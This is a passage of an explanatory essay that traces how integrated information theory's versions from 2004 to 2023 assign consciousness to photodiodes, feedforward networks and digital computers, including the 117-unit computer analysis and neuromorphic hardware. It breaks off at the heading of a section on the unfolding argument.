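Even if software has no Φ, the early theory implied that a computer has some experience. Both early versions allowed complexes to overlap, so a computer with several well-connected circuits and weak links between them would contain a subject for each circuit and another, with a lower Φ, for the whole machine. Balduzzi and Tononi found this arrangement in their modular network, where the modules and the whole network were all complexes.

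Under the 2004 measure, a computer as a whole would almost unavoidably have some Φ, because any connected system has a Φ above zero. Under the 2008 measure, the whole machine could have a Φ of zero if some of its parts copied others, as caches and display memory do. Without the copies, the remaining parts might still form a set that has some Φ and covers most of the machine.

Under the early theory, a computer easily qualified as a subject. By the same reasoning, a person typing at a keyboard and the computer responding to her would form a joint complex, as would two people talking on the telephone, though in each case Φ would be tiny compared with that of a single brain. The exclusion rule, which came before Tononi and Koch's later verdict on computers, prevents a large, loosely connected set from being a subject if it overlaps with a better-integrated one.

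## What did the 2012 and 2014 versions change?

Until 2011, integrated information theory implied that a feedforward circuit could be conscious, that one element could belong to several subjects at once, and that a photodiode had 1 bit of experience. The next revision dropped all three claims. Tononi (2012), in *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, restated the theory as axioms about experience with matching requirements for physical systems. In 2014, Oizumi and colleagues turned these requirements into a new calculation and called the result IIT 3.0.

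The changes that matter for machines are in the rules that decide which sets of elements have any integrated information. The theory still applied to systems regardless of their material. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, point out that every version kept the same basic notions, such as states, connections and repertoires, and that none of these specifies what a system is made of. On their reading, "Is this cellular phone conscious?" remained a legitimate question.

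### Axioms and postulates

Oizumi and colleagues treat the axioms as self-evident truths about experience, and the postulates as assumptions about the physical world.

| Axiom | What it claims about experience | Postulate for physical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Experience undeniably exists. | Mechanisms in a state exist. |
| Composition | Each experience has many aspects in combination, such as a red triangle on the left. | Elementary mechanisms combine into larger ones. |
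| Information | Each experience differs in its own way from other possible ones. | A mechanism must make a specific difference within the system. |
| Integration | Each experience is more than a collection of separate components. | What a mechanism or system specifies must be irreducible to what its parts specify. |
| Exclusion | Each experience has definite borders and its own speed and resolution. | Only the maximum of integrated information counts. |

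Their example of integration is that seeing the word "SONO" in the middle of a blank page is different from seeing "SO" at the right edge of one half-page and "NO" at the left edge of another.

The early measures already covered information and integration, but not composition or exclusion. Composition also widens the meaning of "mechanism" to include any set of elements with causal power in the system, from a single logic gate to the whole system.

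### Every mechanism needs a cause and an effect

The 2008 measure considered only causes. The 2014 calculation looks at both causes and effects, for each mechanism in turn. Cause information is how much the mechanism's present state narrows down the system's past states, and effect information is how much it narrows down the future ones. The mechanism's information is the smaller of the two:

information = min(cause information, effect information)

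Suppose one element receives signals from a system but sends none back, while another acts on the system but is controlled entirely from outside it. An outside observer could learn about the system's past from the first element, but Oizumi and colleagues argue that neither element generates information from the system's own perspective. Their measure takes the smaller of an element's information about the system's past and its information about the system's future, which is zero for both elements.

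They admit that other formulas would fit these two cases equally well. Multiplying the two figures, for example, would also give zero whenever either is zero. They prefer the minimum because they regard each mechanism as a bottleneck, so that information about causes exists for the system only to the extent that it also has effects.

### A new distance measure

The 2008 papers compared repertoires using relative entropy. Oizumi and colleagues replaced it with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one repertoire into the other by moving probability between states as if it were earth. The work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves, and the distance between two states is the number of elements that differ between them.

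Their reason is that a difference in two elements should matter more to a system than a difference in one. Suppose one repertoire makes it certain that a pair of elements is in state 00. Its distance is 1 from a repertoire that makes 01 certain and 2 from one that makes 11 certain. Relative entropy is infinite in both cases.

The paper's main example has three gates, each taking its inputs from the other two. A is an OR gate, B is an AND gate and C is an XOR gate. A is currently on, and B and C are off. The arithmetic below is mine.

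- Cause: A is on, so B and C cannot both have been off. The probability of 1/4 that belonged to that state moves in equal shares of 1/12 to the other three. Two of these differ from it by one element and one differs by two, so the distance is 1/12 + 1/12 + 2/12 = 1/3.
- Effect: if A's state is random, B turns on one time in four. If A is on, B turns on half the time. C turns on half the time either way. The distance is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

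The smaller value is 1/4, so that is A's information about the whole system.

Oizumi and colleagues called the earth mover's distance their current choice. Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues replaced it in *Mechanism Integrated Information* (2021) with a measure that some of them had introduced the year before. They described the new measure as the only one that captures three of the postulates, and showed that it also satisfies integration and exclusion. The 2014 values of Φ therefore depend on a choice that the axioms did not settle at the time. Values of zero are safer, because if a cut changes nothing, the distance between "before" and "after" is zero on any reasonable measure.

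### From one repertoire to a structure

The 2008 measure used a single repertoire for the whole system. In 2014 Oizumi and colleagues started from the system's mechanisms instead. They considered every element and every combination of elements, and kept only those whose causes and effects cannot be divided without loss.

For example, suppose two gates read the same four inputs. One turns on if an even number of inputs are on, and the other if a majority are. When both gates are on, all four inputs must have been on, which can't be inferred from either gate alone, so the pair has an irreducible cause. But if the gates send their signals to separate places, the fact that all four inputs were on makes no difference to what happens next, and the pair doesn't count as a mechanism in its own right. It does count if another gate combines their signals.

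Oizumi and colleagues use φ for the integrated information of a single mechanism and keep Φ for the system. The mechanisms with φ above zero, together with the causes and effects they specify, form the system's cause-effect structure, which the 2014 paper calls a conceptual structure. According to the theory, this structure is the experience, its shape is what the experience is like, and Φ is how much experience there is.

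To find Φ, Oizumi and colleagues cut the system, recalculate the structure and measure how far it has changed. Each mechanism that the cut destroys increases Φ by its φ times the distance between its repertoires and completely uninformative ones. The three gates above have seven possible mechanisms: three single gates, three pairs and the trio. All except the pair A and C have a φ above zero, so the structure contains six. The least damaging cut, which replaces the signals from A and B to C with noise, destroys four of them.

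A high Φ now requires many different mechanisms. Five OR gates that all connect to one another and to themselves have five identical mechanisms and no larger ones, so their Φ is low. Five majority gates, each with a different set of three inputs, have 30 of the 31 possible mechanisms and a high Φ. As in the early versions, specialised networks score higher than homogeneous ones.

This structure refers only to the system itself. The paper describes a ten-element network that recognises lines and dots in a three-pixel display. An observer would call one element a line detector because it turns on when two neighbouring pixels have been lit. From the system's perspective, it specifies only that one or other of two elements below it was on. Even the elements that receive the light specify causes and effects among the other elements, and nothing about the display. In this account, meaning comes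 from the whole structure. By contrast, the test that Koch and Tononi proposed in 2008 required a machine's internal states to be informative about the world. Oizumi and colleagues leave the relation between a system and its surroundings to a separate quantity, "matching", which they planned to study later.

### Cuts in one direction

Under the 2004 measure, one-way influence was enough for a positive Φ. In the 2014 version, a cut blocks signals from one part of the system to the rest but leaves signals in the opposite direction alone. Oizumi and colleagues try both directions for every division of the system and use the cut that changes the structure least. If any part only sends signals to the rest or only receives them, a cut in the unused direction changes nothing, so Φ is zero.

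They compare such a part to an employee who transcribes recordings of a company's board meetings. The board affects him, but he can't affect the board, so he is not an integral part of it. Neither is an employee who prints the agenda and never hears back, because he isn't affected by the board. They call such a system weakly integrated and hold that consciousness requires strong integration, in which each part affects the rest and is affected by it.

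They claim that this requirement comes directly from the axiom of integration, but that seems too strong. Tononi started from the same unity of experience in 2004 and arrived at a measure that accepted one-way influence, as did the 2008 version. By 2014, only the judgement about which physical arrangements correspond to that unity had changed. The analogy with the board is an argument for the new judgement, but nobody learns from the unity of their own visual field whether every part of the underlying system acts on every other.

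Later work has kept the directed cuts. *System Integrated Information* (2023) allows cuts that divide a system into two or more parts, each of which loses its inputs, its outputs or both. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (2026) uses the same kind of cut but treats a single unit as a whole that cannot be reduced. In the 2014 version, a single element could not be a complex because there was no way to divide it.

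### The photodiode from 2004 to 2014

The one-way pair of sensor and detector had a Φ of 1 bit in both early versions, but under the 2014 rules its Φ is zero. The sensor has an effect within the pair but no cause there, and the detector has a cause but no effect. Since the 2014 version counts only the smaller of an element's cause and effect information, both elements have none, so the pair has no mechanisms and no structure. The cuts independently give the same result, because the detector sends no signals to the sensor that a cut could block.

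Longer chains have zero Φ because of the directed cuts. In a chain of four copying elements, 1→2→3→4, elements 2 and 3 each have a cause and an effect within the chain, so they still have information under the minimum rule. But no connection runs back to element 1, so a cut from the other three elements to element 1 changes nothing, and Φ is zero. Of the changes made in 2012 and 2014, only the directed cuts ruled out consciousness in feedforward systems of every size.

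Oizumi and colleagues then describe a "minimally conscious" photodiode. Its detector has two light inputs and a third input from a second element, the predictor, and turns on if at least two of the three are on. The predictor copies the detector, and when only one light input is on, the detector also copies the predictor.

The paper gives this pair two mechanisms and a Φ of 1. The present author's arithmetic, using the earth mover's distance, gives the same value:

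1. The detector's state fixes the predictor's past state, which would otherwise be on half the time. The distance is 1/2. It fixes the predictor's next state in the same way, for another 1/2. Its φ is the smaller of the two, 1/2.
2. The predictor's values are the same.
3. A cut in either direction removes the cause of one element and the effect of the other, so both mechanisms disappear.
4. Each one adds its φ multiplied by its total distance from uninformative repertoires: 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2. The two together give a Φ of 1.

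This value of 1 measures the work of moving probability between states and is not in bits, so it can't be compared with the 2 bits that a mutually copying pair had in the early versions.

The photodiode's experience contains nothing like light, because each element specifies something only about the other. A blue-light detector or temperature sensor with the same wiring would have the same structure and experience, which Oizumi and colleagues describe as roughly "it is like this rather than not like this".

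Another change from 2008 affects this example. The 2008 version treated signals from outside a set of elements as noise, while the 2014 version keeps the outside elements in their actual states as background conditions. The photodiode's two light inputs are part of this background, so its Φ depends on them. If both are on, the detector turns on whatever the predictor does, and if both are off, it stays off. In either case the predictor has no influence on the detector, so the loop is broken and Φ is zero. Under the 2014 rules, the photodiode is therefore conscious only when exactly one light input is on, and not in bright light or complete darkness. The paper reports Φ with one input on and does not mention the other two cases.

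Activity, by contrast, is still unnecessary. In the paper's example, four elements, all off, copy one another in a ring. Each specifies that its predecessor was off and that its successor will be off, so the ring is a complex. The least damaging cut severs one connection and destroys two mechanisms, so by the same arithmetic Φ is again 1. Φ is 1 for a ring of any size, even though larger rings have more mechanisms, because the least damaging cut always severs one connection.

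### Only the maximum counts

The early versions allowed complexes to overlap. The exclusion postulate forbids this: "Of all overlapping sets of elements, only one set can be conscious". A complex must have a higher Φ than every set that shares an element with it, whether larger or smaller.

In one of the paper's networks, elements A to E are integrated as a whole, and under the early rules they might have formed a complex. But A, B and C have a higher Φ by themselves, so they form the major complex, which rules out the set of five. The remaining two, D and E, form a minor complex with a lower Φ. Other elements belong to no complex because they lie on a one-way chain or lack inputs or outputs.

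Moon and Pae single out the treatment of overlap as a significant change in a notion that otherwise stayed the same. The third subject in Tononi's 2004 model of a divided brain no longer exists, because it overlaps with both hemispheres. Two people on the telephone no longer form a joint subject. Neither do a person and the computer she is typing on, because her brain alone has a higher Φ than the two together.

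Oizumi and colleagues derive the rule from the fact that each experience has definite borders: some things are in it and others are not. But the third subject in the divided brain could also have had an experience with definite borders without either hemisphere noticing. A person can't tell from her own experience whether another subject shares some of her neurons.

A second argument, a version of Occam's razor for causes, fills part of this gap. The paper's example is a neuron with a few strong synapses and many weak ones. When the neuron fires, the cause could be the strong synapses, the strong ones and some of the weak ones, or all of them along with stray receptors and cosmic rays. To keep this list finite, Oizumi and colleagues allow a mechanism one cause and one effect, and choose the ones with the highest φ. In a calculation with two strong inputs and four weak ones, the cause is the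 two strong inputs. Applying the razor to whole systems assumes that an extra subject is as redundant as an extra cause. Someone who thinks that both sets really integrate information could reply that the razor removes a subject for the sake of a simpler count.

The rule also makes a subject's existence depend on its neighbours. Suppose engineers strengthened the links connecting the group ABC to the pair DE until all five together had a higher Φ than ABC alone. ABC would then stop being a subject, even if the connections among A, B and C had not changed.

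Exclusion also applies to grain, the scale in space and time at which a system is described. Tononi had earlier allowed for consciousness at several scales at once, but in the 2014 version a system can be conscious at no more than one grain, the one with the highest Φ. All the examples in the 2014 paper assume that single gates and single time steps are already the best grain, and the paper gives no procedure for deciding which groups of elements may serve as larger units.

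Minor complexes also allow the theory to reinterpret some psychological experiments. People can judge the meaning of things they are not aware of seeing, for instance when flashing images in one eye suppress a picture in the other. Psychologists usually attribute these judgements to unconscious processes. Oizumi and colleagues suggest that some may come from minor complexes that are "paraconscious", or conscious alongside the person who is speaking. They propose looking for these complexes with experiments in which both the minor complex and the speaker could report. Without such experiments, the suggestion is hard to refute, because any complicated ability that appears without awareness could belong to a second subject or to a feedforward circuit.

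### The versions compared

Entries marked "paper" come from that version's publications. I calculated those marked "arithmetic" by applying that version's definition. The elements are all on/off, and the 2014 values are not in bits.

| System | 2004 | 2008 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way pair: a detector copies a sensor | 1 bit (arithmetic) | 1 bit (paper) | 0 (paper) |
| Mutually copying pair | 2 bits (arithmetic) | 2 bits (paper) | 1 (paper) |
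| Feedforward chain of four copying elements | 1 bit (arithmetic) | 1 bit (arithmetic) | 0 (paper) |
| Camera chip as a whole | 0 (arithmetic) | 0 (paper, for two photodiodes) | 0 (arithmetic) |
| Overlapping complexes | Allowed (paper) | Allowed (paper) | Not allowed (paper) |

In both early versions, the chain's weakest cut runs through the middle, and only 1 bit crosses it. The corresponding figure for the 2004 paper's own chain, whose elements were not limited to on and off, was 10 bits.

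The chip as a whole has zero Φ in every version. But if each of its photodiodes is a sensor with a detector, the early definitions make the camera a million separate subjects with 1 bit each, whereas under the 2014 version it contains none. Tononi's original intuition that the camera is unconscious therefore fits the 2014 version better than the two versions that used the camera as an illustration.

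### The feedforward twin

Assigning zero Φ to feedforward systems also meant that a conscious system could have an unconscious double that behaves the same way. Oizumi and colleagues first show that feedforward networks of any size have zero Φ. The input layer has no causes within the network and the output layer has no effects within it, so neither can belong to a complex. The same then applies to the next layers in, and so on until no layers remain.

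They then compare two networks. One is recurrent and forms a complex in every state it can enter. In the state shown in the paper, it has 17 mechanisms and a Φ of 0.76. The other is feedforward and has a Φ of zero, although it responds to inputs exactly as the first does over at least four time steps, which covers 9⁴ = 6,561 possible input sequences.

The feedforward twin is the recurrent network unfolded over time. The recurrent network remembers earlier inputs because its signals circulate. In the twin, each state that must be remembered travels down a chain of extra elements, one for each time step, and later layers combine these stored states. The twin needs many more elements and connections, and its early layers have to run faster to make up for their number. Its memory is only as long as its chains, so it is guaranteed to match the recurrent network only for a limited time.

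Unlike the unintegrated counting system of 2008, which only replayed a stored sequence, the feedforward twin responds correctly to every input. It has no Φ under the new version, but would have had some under the 2004 measure.

Oizumi and colleagues use the example to argue that behaviour cannot settle whether something is conscious. They mention phone assistants that answer difficult questions and could be made to report on their inner feelings, and networks, mainly feedforward ones, that had recently learned to recognise cats, faces and pedestrians. On their account, consciousness depends on how a system performs a function. Critics later used the same example against the theory, arguing that if two systems respond identically, no experiment on their behaviour could confirm that only one is conscious.

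Moon and Pae argue that the definition of information leaves it unclear what consciousness is for. If integrated information depends only on causes and effects inside the system, it has no necessary connection with what the system does, and the same goes for consciousness if the two are identical. They see no reason why we would need consciousness if we could do everything without it.

Oizumi and colleagues argue that integrated networks have practical advantages. They need fewer elements and less wiring, work faster, and can learn flexibly from what they already know, so evolution would tend to favour them. This may answer the question Koch left open in 2009 of why natural selection should favour creatures with a high Φ. It explains why brains have loops, but not why experience should accompany them. The advantages also depend on the resources that elements and wiring require, which differ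 between machines and animals.

The 2014 paper reached no conclusion about computers. Oizumi and colleagues list "computer architectures" alongside ant colonies as systems that might divide into major and minor complexes in unknown ways. Exact calculation was feasible only for systems of about a dozen elements, so they could not work out the answer for a real machine.

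## Why does the later theory deny consciousness to digital computers?

Tononi and Koch drew a conclusion about computers within weeks after the theory's 2014 version was published on 8 May. They dated the first draft of *Consciousness* 26 May 2014, and a critique, *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, quoted their claim about simulated brains in April 2015, a month before the journal version came out. The journal version contains the best-known form of the claim, that digital computers "would experience next to nothing" even if they behaved exactly as people do and ran faithful simulations of a human brain.

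### The argument of 2015

Tononi and Koch consider the simulated brain separately from the machine that runs it. They argue that the simulated brain is not conscious because it is only virtual, and consciousness requires real cause-effect power, which is a physical system's ability to shape its own possible past and future states. A computer simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the machine, and for the same reason a simulation of a brain doesn't have the brain's experience.

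The gravity analogy explains the proponents' view but gives it little support. Everyone agrees that simulated gravity attracts nothing. But a simulated calculator really does add, and functionalists think consciousness is more like adding than like gravity.

The analogy also leaves out the physical computer, which Tononi and Koch accept is as real as the brain. They say one should analyse its actual components, such as transistors, to find the sets of components and the time scale at which Φ is highest. They suspect this would show that the computer consists of many tiny complexes with low Φ and no large one with high Φ.

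The later theory denies consciousness to digital computers for two reasons. First, the components of digital circuits have low fan-in and fan-out, the numbers of signals a component receives and sends. A logic gate usually connects to a few other gates, whereas an average human neuron has about 2,000 synapses, so the state of one gate provides little information about the rest of the machine. Second, the theory's proponents expect a computer's cause-effect power to be highest at the time scale of its clock. At 3 gigahertz, one clock cycle lasts a third of a nanosecond, about 300 million times shorter than the roughly 100-millisecond time scale of human experience.

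Tononi and Koch did not calculate Φ for a computer. The closest example in the paper is a small schematic system in which five complexes have a Φ of 0.19 each and the larger system they form by interacting has a Φ of 0.03. The example illustrates why a group of interacting subjects need not be a subject itself, but it isn't evidence that a computer is such a group.

Giving each gate only a few inputs doesn't guarantee a low Φ either, since each gate in the XOR grid of 2008 interacts only with its neighbours. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, reports that Tononi stood by the grid's unlimited Φ in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. So the verdict on computers must depend on how their gates are arranged, which the 2015 paper doesn't examine.

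The phrase "next to nothing" allows for tiny complexes, whose Φ is slightly above zero. An ordinary memory cell could be one. Its core is two inverters, which are gates that turn on when their input is off. Each feeds the other, so the cell keeps its state until another circuit overwrites it. Swapping the labels "on" and "off" for one inverter turns the pair into two elements that copy each other, and such a pair has a Φ of 1 under the 2014 definition. The cell is therefore a complex unless it is part of a better-integrated set. A chip with billions of such cells would then contain billions of minimal subjects.

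Tononi and Koch compare such cases to matter at one degree above absolute zero, which still contains some heat but is as cold as anything gets in practice. They present all their conclusions about machines as extrapolations. In their view, researchers should test the theory first on healthy people, then on monkeys trained to give reports, and only then apply it to newborn babies, photodiodes and computers. Their denial that digital computers are conscious can therefore be no more certain than the evidence that Φ tracks consciousness in humans.

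### The verdict from 2017 to 2021

Koch and Tononi returned to the question in a June 2017 sequel in *IEEE Spectrum*. An Engineering Ethics Blog post about the sequel added that people were trying to build computers organised like brains but were far behind those simulating neural networks on ordinary hardware.

GeekWire reported that Koch's book for general readers, *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019), denies that anyone could upload consciousness into a computer. In 2008, Koch's doubts about simulated brains had been purely practical.

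Later advocates have combined IIT with other arguments. The abstract of *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, a talk for MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, gives three reasons to think that a machine could pass a demanding Turing test and feel nothing: intelligent behaviour is a different concept from experience, clinical cases suggest that intelligence depends on the front of the cortex and experience on the back, and IIT makes a prediction about conventional computers. Only the third reason bears directly on machines. The other two show that intelligence and experience can be separate, but leave open whether they are separate in a computer.

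Albantakis and Tononi were still cautious in *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), writing that a physical computer "would likely not form one causal entity" but would break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. As in the 2015 paper, this was an expectation about how an analysis would turn out.

### Computers have loops

Computers contain plenty of feedback, so the result that feedforward systems have a Φ of exactly zero, which holds in every version of the theory since 2014, does not apply to them. The memory cell described above is a loop, as are a counter that adds one to its own last value and a processor that writes its results back to the registers it reads from. In 2015, Tononi and Koch distinguished feedforward networks, which they held to be unconscious because they have no feedback, from computers, whose feedback they claimed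 joins their parts only into small fragments.

Discussions of AI can easily blur the difference between a program and the hardware that runs it. *Intelligence Without Consciousness the Rise of the IIT Zombies*, a preprint, confirms that feedforward neural networks have zero Φ under both the 2014 and the 2023 versions of the theory, and tests 16 networks, half of them recurrent. However, the neural networks in today's AI systems are normally programs. If only physical components count, loops in a program's diagram do not raise the chip's Φ, and their absence does not make it zero. The zero result applies only to a feedforward network built as a circuit, with a physical component for each element.

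In Cerullo's hypothetical example, tiny devices replace a person's neurons and take their instructions by radio from a "feed-forward algorithm run in a digital computer". He infers that IIT would give the hybrid zero Φ. He may be right, because the devices would no longer act on one another directly. But the computer has loops even when its algorithm has none, so calling the algorithm feedforward doesn't explain why Φ would be zero.

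A case against ordinary computers therefore has to show that their loops produce only small complexes.

### A computer with 117 units

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Koch and Tononi (2024), made this case by designing a very small stored-program computer and analysing it with the theory's mathematics. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) summarise the work in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* and propose extending it to other kinds of machine.

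The target system, which the computer simulates, has four on/off units called P, Q, R and S. Together they have 16 possible states, so a list of the state that follows each one, 64 bits in all, fully describes what the target does. The computer has 117 on/off units.

1. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the current state of the simulated system.
2. Program and instruction registers hold the target's table of transitions.
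3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several inputs, combines the current state with the table to obtain the next state.
4. Buffer units hold this next state until the clock allows the data registers to change.

One pass through these steps takes 8 updates. The data registers stay the same during the pass, then move to the state that the target would have entered. The two systems go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

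Marshall and colleagues describe the results in terms of IIT 4.0, the 2023 version. The 2014 version used Φ both to identify complexes and to measure how conscious they were, but IIT 4.0 uses a separate quantity for each. System integrated information, φs, is the cause-effect power that a set of units loses across its minimum partition, and the sets with the highest φs are the complexes. Φ is the amount of consciousness a complex has. It is calculated from the complex's cause-effect structure by adding up the integrated information of its distinctions, which are subsets of units with their own irreducible causes and effects, and of its relations, which are the overlaps among those causes and effects.

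| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole system | Above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ of each complex | High for a system of its size | 6 or less |
| Distinctions and relations | Many | Few in each complex |

According to the theory, the computer therefore contains 24 separate subjects but is not itself a subject. Their values cannot be added together because nothing has all of their experiences. Marshall and colleagues report that the result is much the same in the computer's other states.

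Findlay and colleagues also changed the simulation's target, replacing P, Q, R and S with four units, W, X, Y and Z, that follow Rule 110, in which each cell in a row turns on or off according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The new target had a substantially different cause-effect structure. The computer simulated the new target just as faithfully, but the computer's complexes remained simple and much like the earlier ones. In these examples, the theory's result for the computer depends on its hardware and hardly at all on the function it performs.

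The 117 units have about 1.7 × 10³⁵ subsets, far too many to examine one at a time. Marshall and colleagues explain that the computer's design made the calculation feasible. A conventional computer channels most influence through a few central parts, and these bottlenecks break up the complexes and allow mathematical shortcuts.

Marshall and colleagues argue that one could enlarge the same computer without limit, so that it could simulate any system to any precision. They argue that its complexes would still be small, because the bottlenecks would remain at every size. This is convincing for machines enlarged by adding registers and program memory to the same design. It is less convincing for a commercial processor, which has several cores, layers of cache and many wide connections between them. Such a chip might still fragment, but an analysis of 117 units doesn't establish how large the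 fragments would be.

The computer also works from a complete table of its target's transitions. For a brain of 86 billion neurons, treated as on/off units, the table would need 2 to the power of 86 billion rows, so a feasible simulation would have to compute each neuron's next state another way. Findlay and colleagues hedge on this point, concluding that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour without our experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain". Their paper first appeared in December 2024, and *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) still lists it as a preprint.

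### Which components can count as units?

The 117 units are the computer's smallest parts, but the later theory does not restrict the analysis to the smallest parts. In 2008 Balduzzi and Tononi insisted on working up from elementary components. By 2015 Tononi and Koch had relaxed this requirement, writing that neurons and logic gates are, strictly speaking, large elements made of molecules, which are made of atoms, and that the right level of analysis is the one with the most cause-effect power. This allows neurons to be the units of the brain, but it could also allow software states to be the units of a computer.

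Findlay and colleagues' computer raises the same problem as the simulated AND gates did under the early theory. If an analyst sets the registers P′, Q′, R′ and S′ to any of their 16 states, with the rest of the machine in its normal condition, then 8 updates later they are in the state that the target would have entered. If the registers were allowable units at this time scale, they would have the target's structure and Φ.

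Tononi's group has worked on the problem for more than a decade. The Cirelli-Tononi Lab lists papers on larger grains from 2013 and 2016, on treating groups of elements as black boxes from 2018, and on a system's "intrinsic units" from 2024. Marshall and colleagues explain the resulting rule that a large unit may consist of several small ones and take several small time steps to update, but must itself satisfy the postulates, in a form adapted to parts of a complex. It therefore needs integrated cause-effect power of its own. Otherwise, an analyst could assemble an integrated whole from components that aren't integrated.

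The rule excludes the eight-element units of the 2008 "observer pitfalls", and also the groups of memory cells that store a simulated neuron's voltage, if the elements in each group don't influence one another. A cluster of cortical neurons that strongly excite one another might pass.

The four data registers are harder to rule out in this way, because each holds a single on/off state and involves no grouping in space. But P′ influences Q′ only through the multiplexer and other parts of the machine. In the 2014 version, components outside a candidate set are fixed background conditions, so they cannot carry a signal from one member to another. Bringing the multiplexer and the program registers inside the set by assigning them to the large units does not solve this, because all four simulated units depend on the same shared parts and a component can belong to only one unit.

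Marshall and colleagues report that the computer still does not reproduce the target's structure at larger grains, because the groups of components that qualify as units don't match the simulated function and the bottlenecks still prevent a complex with high Φ.

The requirement is a sensible way to stop an analyst from creating Φ by relabelling. But introspection gives it little support, since people cannot tell from their own experience whether each unit responsible for that experience is internally integrated.

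### What the verdict would be without each ingredient

**Physical components.** The theory requires a system's elements to be physical components, not states of a program. If program states could be elements, a faithful simulation of a brain would have the same transition table as the brain, at the grain being simulated, and therefore the same Φ and the same experience. Of all the theory's ingredients, this requirement matters most for the claim that simulated brains are not conscious. Its earliest form is the 2008 rule about elementary components.

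Since 2014, the theory has assigned zero Φ (or, in IIT 4.0, zero φs) to any system with a part that only sends signals or only receives them. A computer's clock usually drives the other parts without receiving anything from them, so the machine as a whole can't be a complex. Under the 2004 definition, one-way influence was enough, so the whole 117-unit computer would have had some Φ and would have been a subject unless a larger system with more Φ contained it. But the newer requirement doesn't show that the rest of the machine, without its clock, has a low value. A computer in which nearly every part both sends and receives signals could still contain a large complex.

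Without exclusion, the rule that overlapping sets can't all be conscious, a computer might contain more subjects, including large, weakly integrated ones that overlap with the small ones. A software-level subject might even exist alongside the hardware-level ones, if the rules on units allowed it. In the 2014 version, however, exclusion could never remove a machine's most conscious set, because the set with the highest Φ always survives.

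In IIT 4.0, by contrast, φs determines which sets of units are complexes, while Φ measures how conscious each complex is, and the definitions don't guarantee that the two rankings agree. Exclusion could therefore rule out a large set with a high Φ in favor of small sets with a higher φs, which could in principle make a machine much less conscious. Exclusion didn't have this effect on the 117-unit computer as a whole, because its φs is zero before any comparison with its parts.

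Marshall and colleagues justify exclusion with a principle of "maximal existence", by which only the entity that exists the most, among competing entities, exists. Under a companion principle, "minimal existence", something cannot exist more than the least it exists, which is why applying the theory involves finding a system's weakest partition. Tononi's group assumes both principles in addition to the axioms, and a critic could accept the axioms without them.

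If the theory allowed only the finest grain, computers would remain fragmented, since Findlay and colleagues found the 24 complexes at that grain. But the brain might not qualify as conscious either, because its finest components are molecules or atoms, and it is unclear that these would form a single complex with high Φ. If the theory instead chose the grain with the highest Φ and allowed any grouping of components, the brain's neurons would still count as units, but so could the units that a computer simulates. To deny consciousness to computers but not to brains, the theory needs a rule between these two, and the requirement that units be integrated provides one.

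Together, these rules still don't imply that a digital chip must have a low Φ. The XOR grid has physical components, feedback and a high Φ. The 117-unit computer has low values because its parts communicate through bottlenecks, which is an engineering choice. The rules on units separate the software from the hardware, and the hardware's design then determines how much consciousness it has.

### Neuromorphic hardware

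Tononi and Koch have never denied consciousness to all machines. As Cerullo points out, they exempt electronic devices with connections and dynamics like the brain's. Albantakis and Tononi said that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

Marshall and colleagues restrict their 2025 conclusion to conventional, modular computers of the von Neumann type, in which a processor fetches its instructions and data from memory. They say computers aren't conscious "in virtue of what they do", but that it remains to be studied whether computers could be conscious "in virtue of what they are". Their main examples of systems that might have a richer structure are neuromorphic systems and quantum computers.

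Neuromorphic hardware is promising on this theory because many components work in parallel, communicate when an event occurs rather than in turn, and adapt locally. Without a central part that every signal has to pass through, the system has no obvious place to break into fragments. But a chip described as neuromorphic would have the same kind of bottleneck as the 117-unit computer if it stored thousands of model neurons in memory and updated them one after another through a shared circuit.

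Marshall and colleagues plan to design a neuromorphic model, program it to reproduce a simple target, and compare the cause-effect structures of the two. They suggest BrainScaleS, a neuromorphic platform available through the European infrastructure EBRAINS, as a practical way to run such simulations. They foresee that the hardware may have hardly any cause-effect structure of its own, a rich structure unrelated to the function it performs, or a rich structure that matches the target's. In the second case, the machine might be conscious, but its experience would be unrelated to the task an observer sees it performing, so its words and actions would not reveal what it felt.

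For now, the theory is hard to apply to neuromorphic systems, which might qualify as conscious, and easier to apply to the digital computers it rules out. The shortcuts that made the 117-unit computer tractable to analyze depend on its bottlenecks, so a neuromorphic system requires the full search over sets, partitions and grains. Marshall and colleagues propose approximations and statistical estimates with confidence intervals. Existing substitutes, including Barrett and Seth's ΦE, are not adequate because researchers have not systematically checked them against φs.

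Marshall and colleagues now describe indeterminism as essential to intrinsic cause-effect power, because a system must have alternative states available to it. Engineers, however, design digital gates to behave the same way every time. If the requirement holds strictly, a perfectly deterministic gate would contribute nothing, and conventional computers would look even less conscious than they did in 2024. The requirement would also affect the four-unit target, which received a high Φ even though it follows fixed rules. The planned neuromorphic study would add controlled randomness to both the target and the machine, which should show how much of the earlier contrast between them remains.

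In 2015 Tononi and Koch suggested a more direct test of silicon. Experimenters would connect a small neuromorphic circuit to a person's brain and see whether her experience changes when, and only when, the circuit becomes part of her main complex. Her own report would be stronger evidence than any computer's. But a circuit outside the complex could also change her experience, as the retina does on Tononi's account. The experimenters would therefore need an independent way to tell whether the circuit had joined the complex, and nobody can yet calculate that for a human brain.

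## Does the case against digital computers hold up?

Tononi and Koch's verdict on digital computers depends on the claim that two systems can behave identically while only one of them has experiences. Some critics argue that nobody could have evidence of such a difference. Others accept that the difference is possible but doubt that Φ measures it, because the rules that classify a laptop as unconscious also classify some trivial circuits as highly conscious.

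### The unfolding argument

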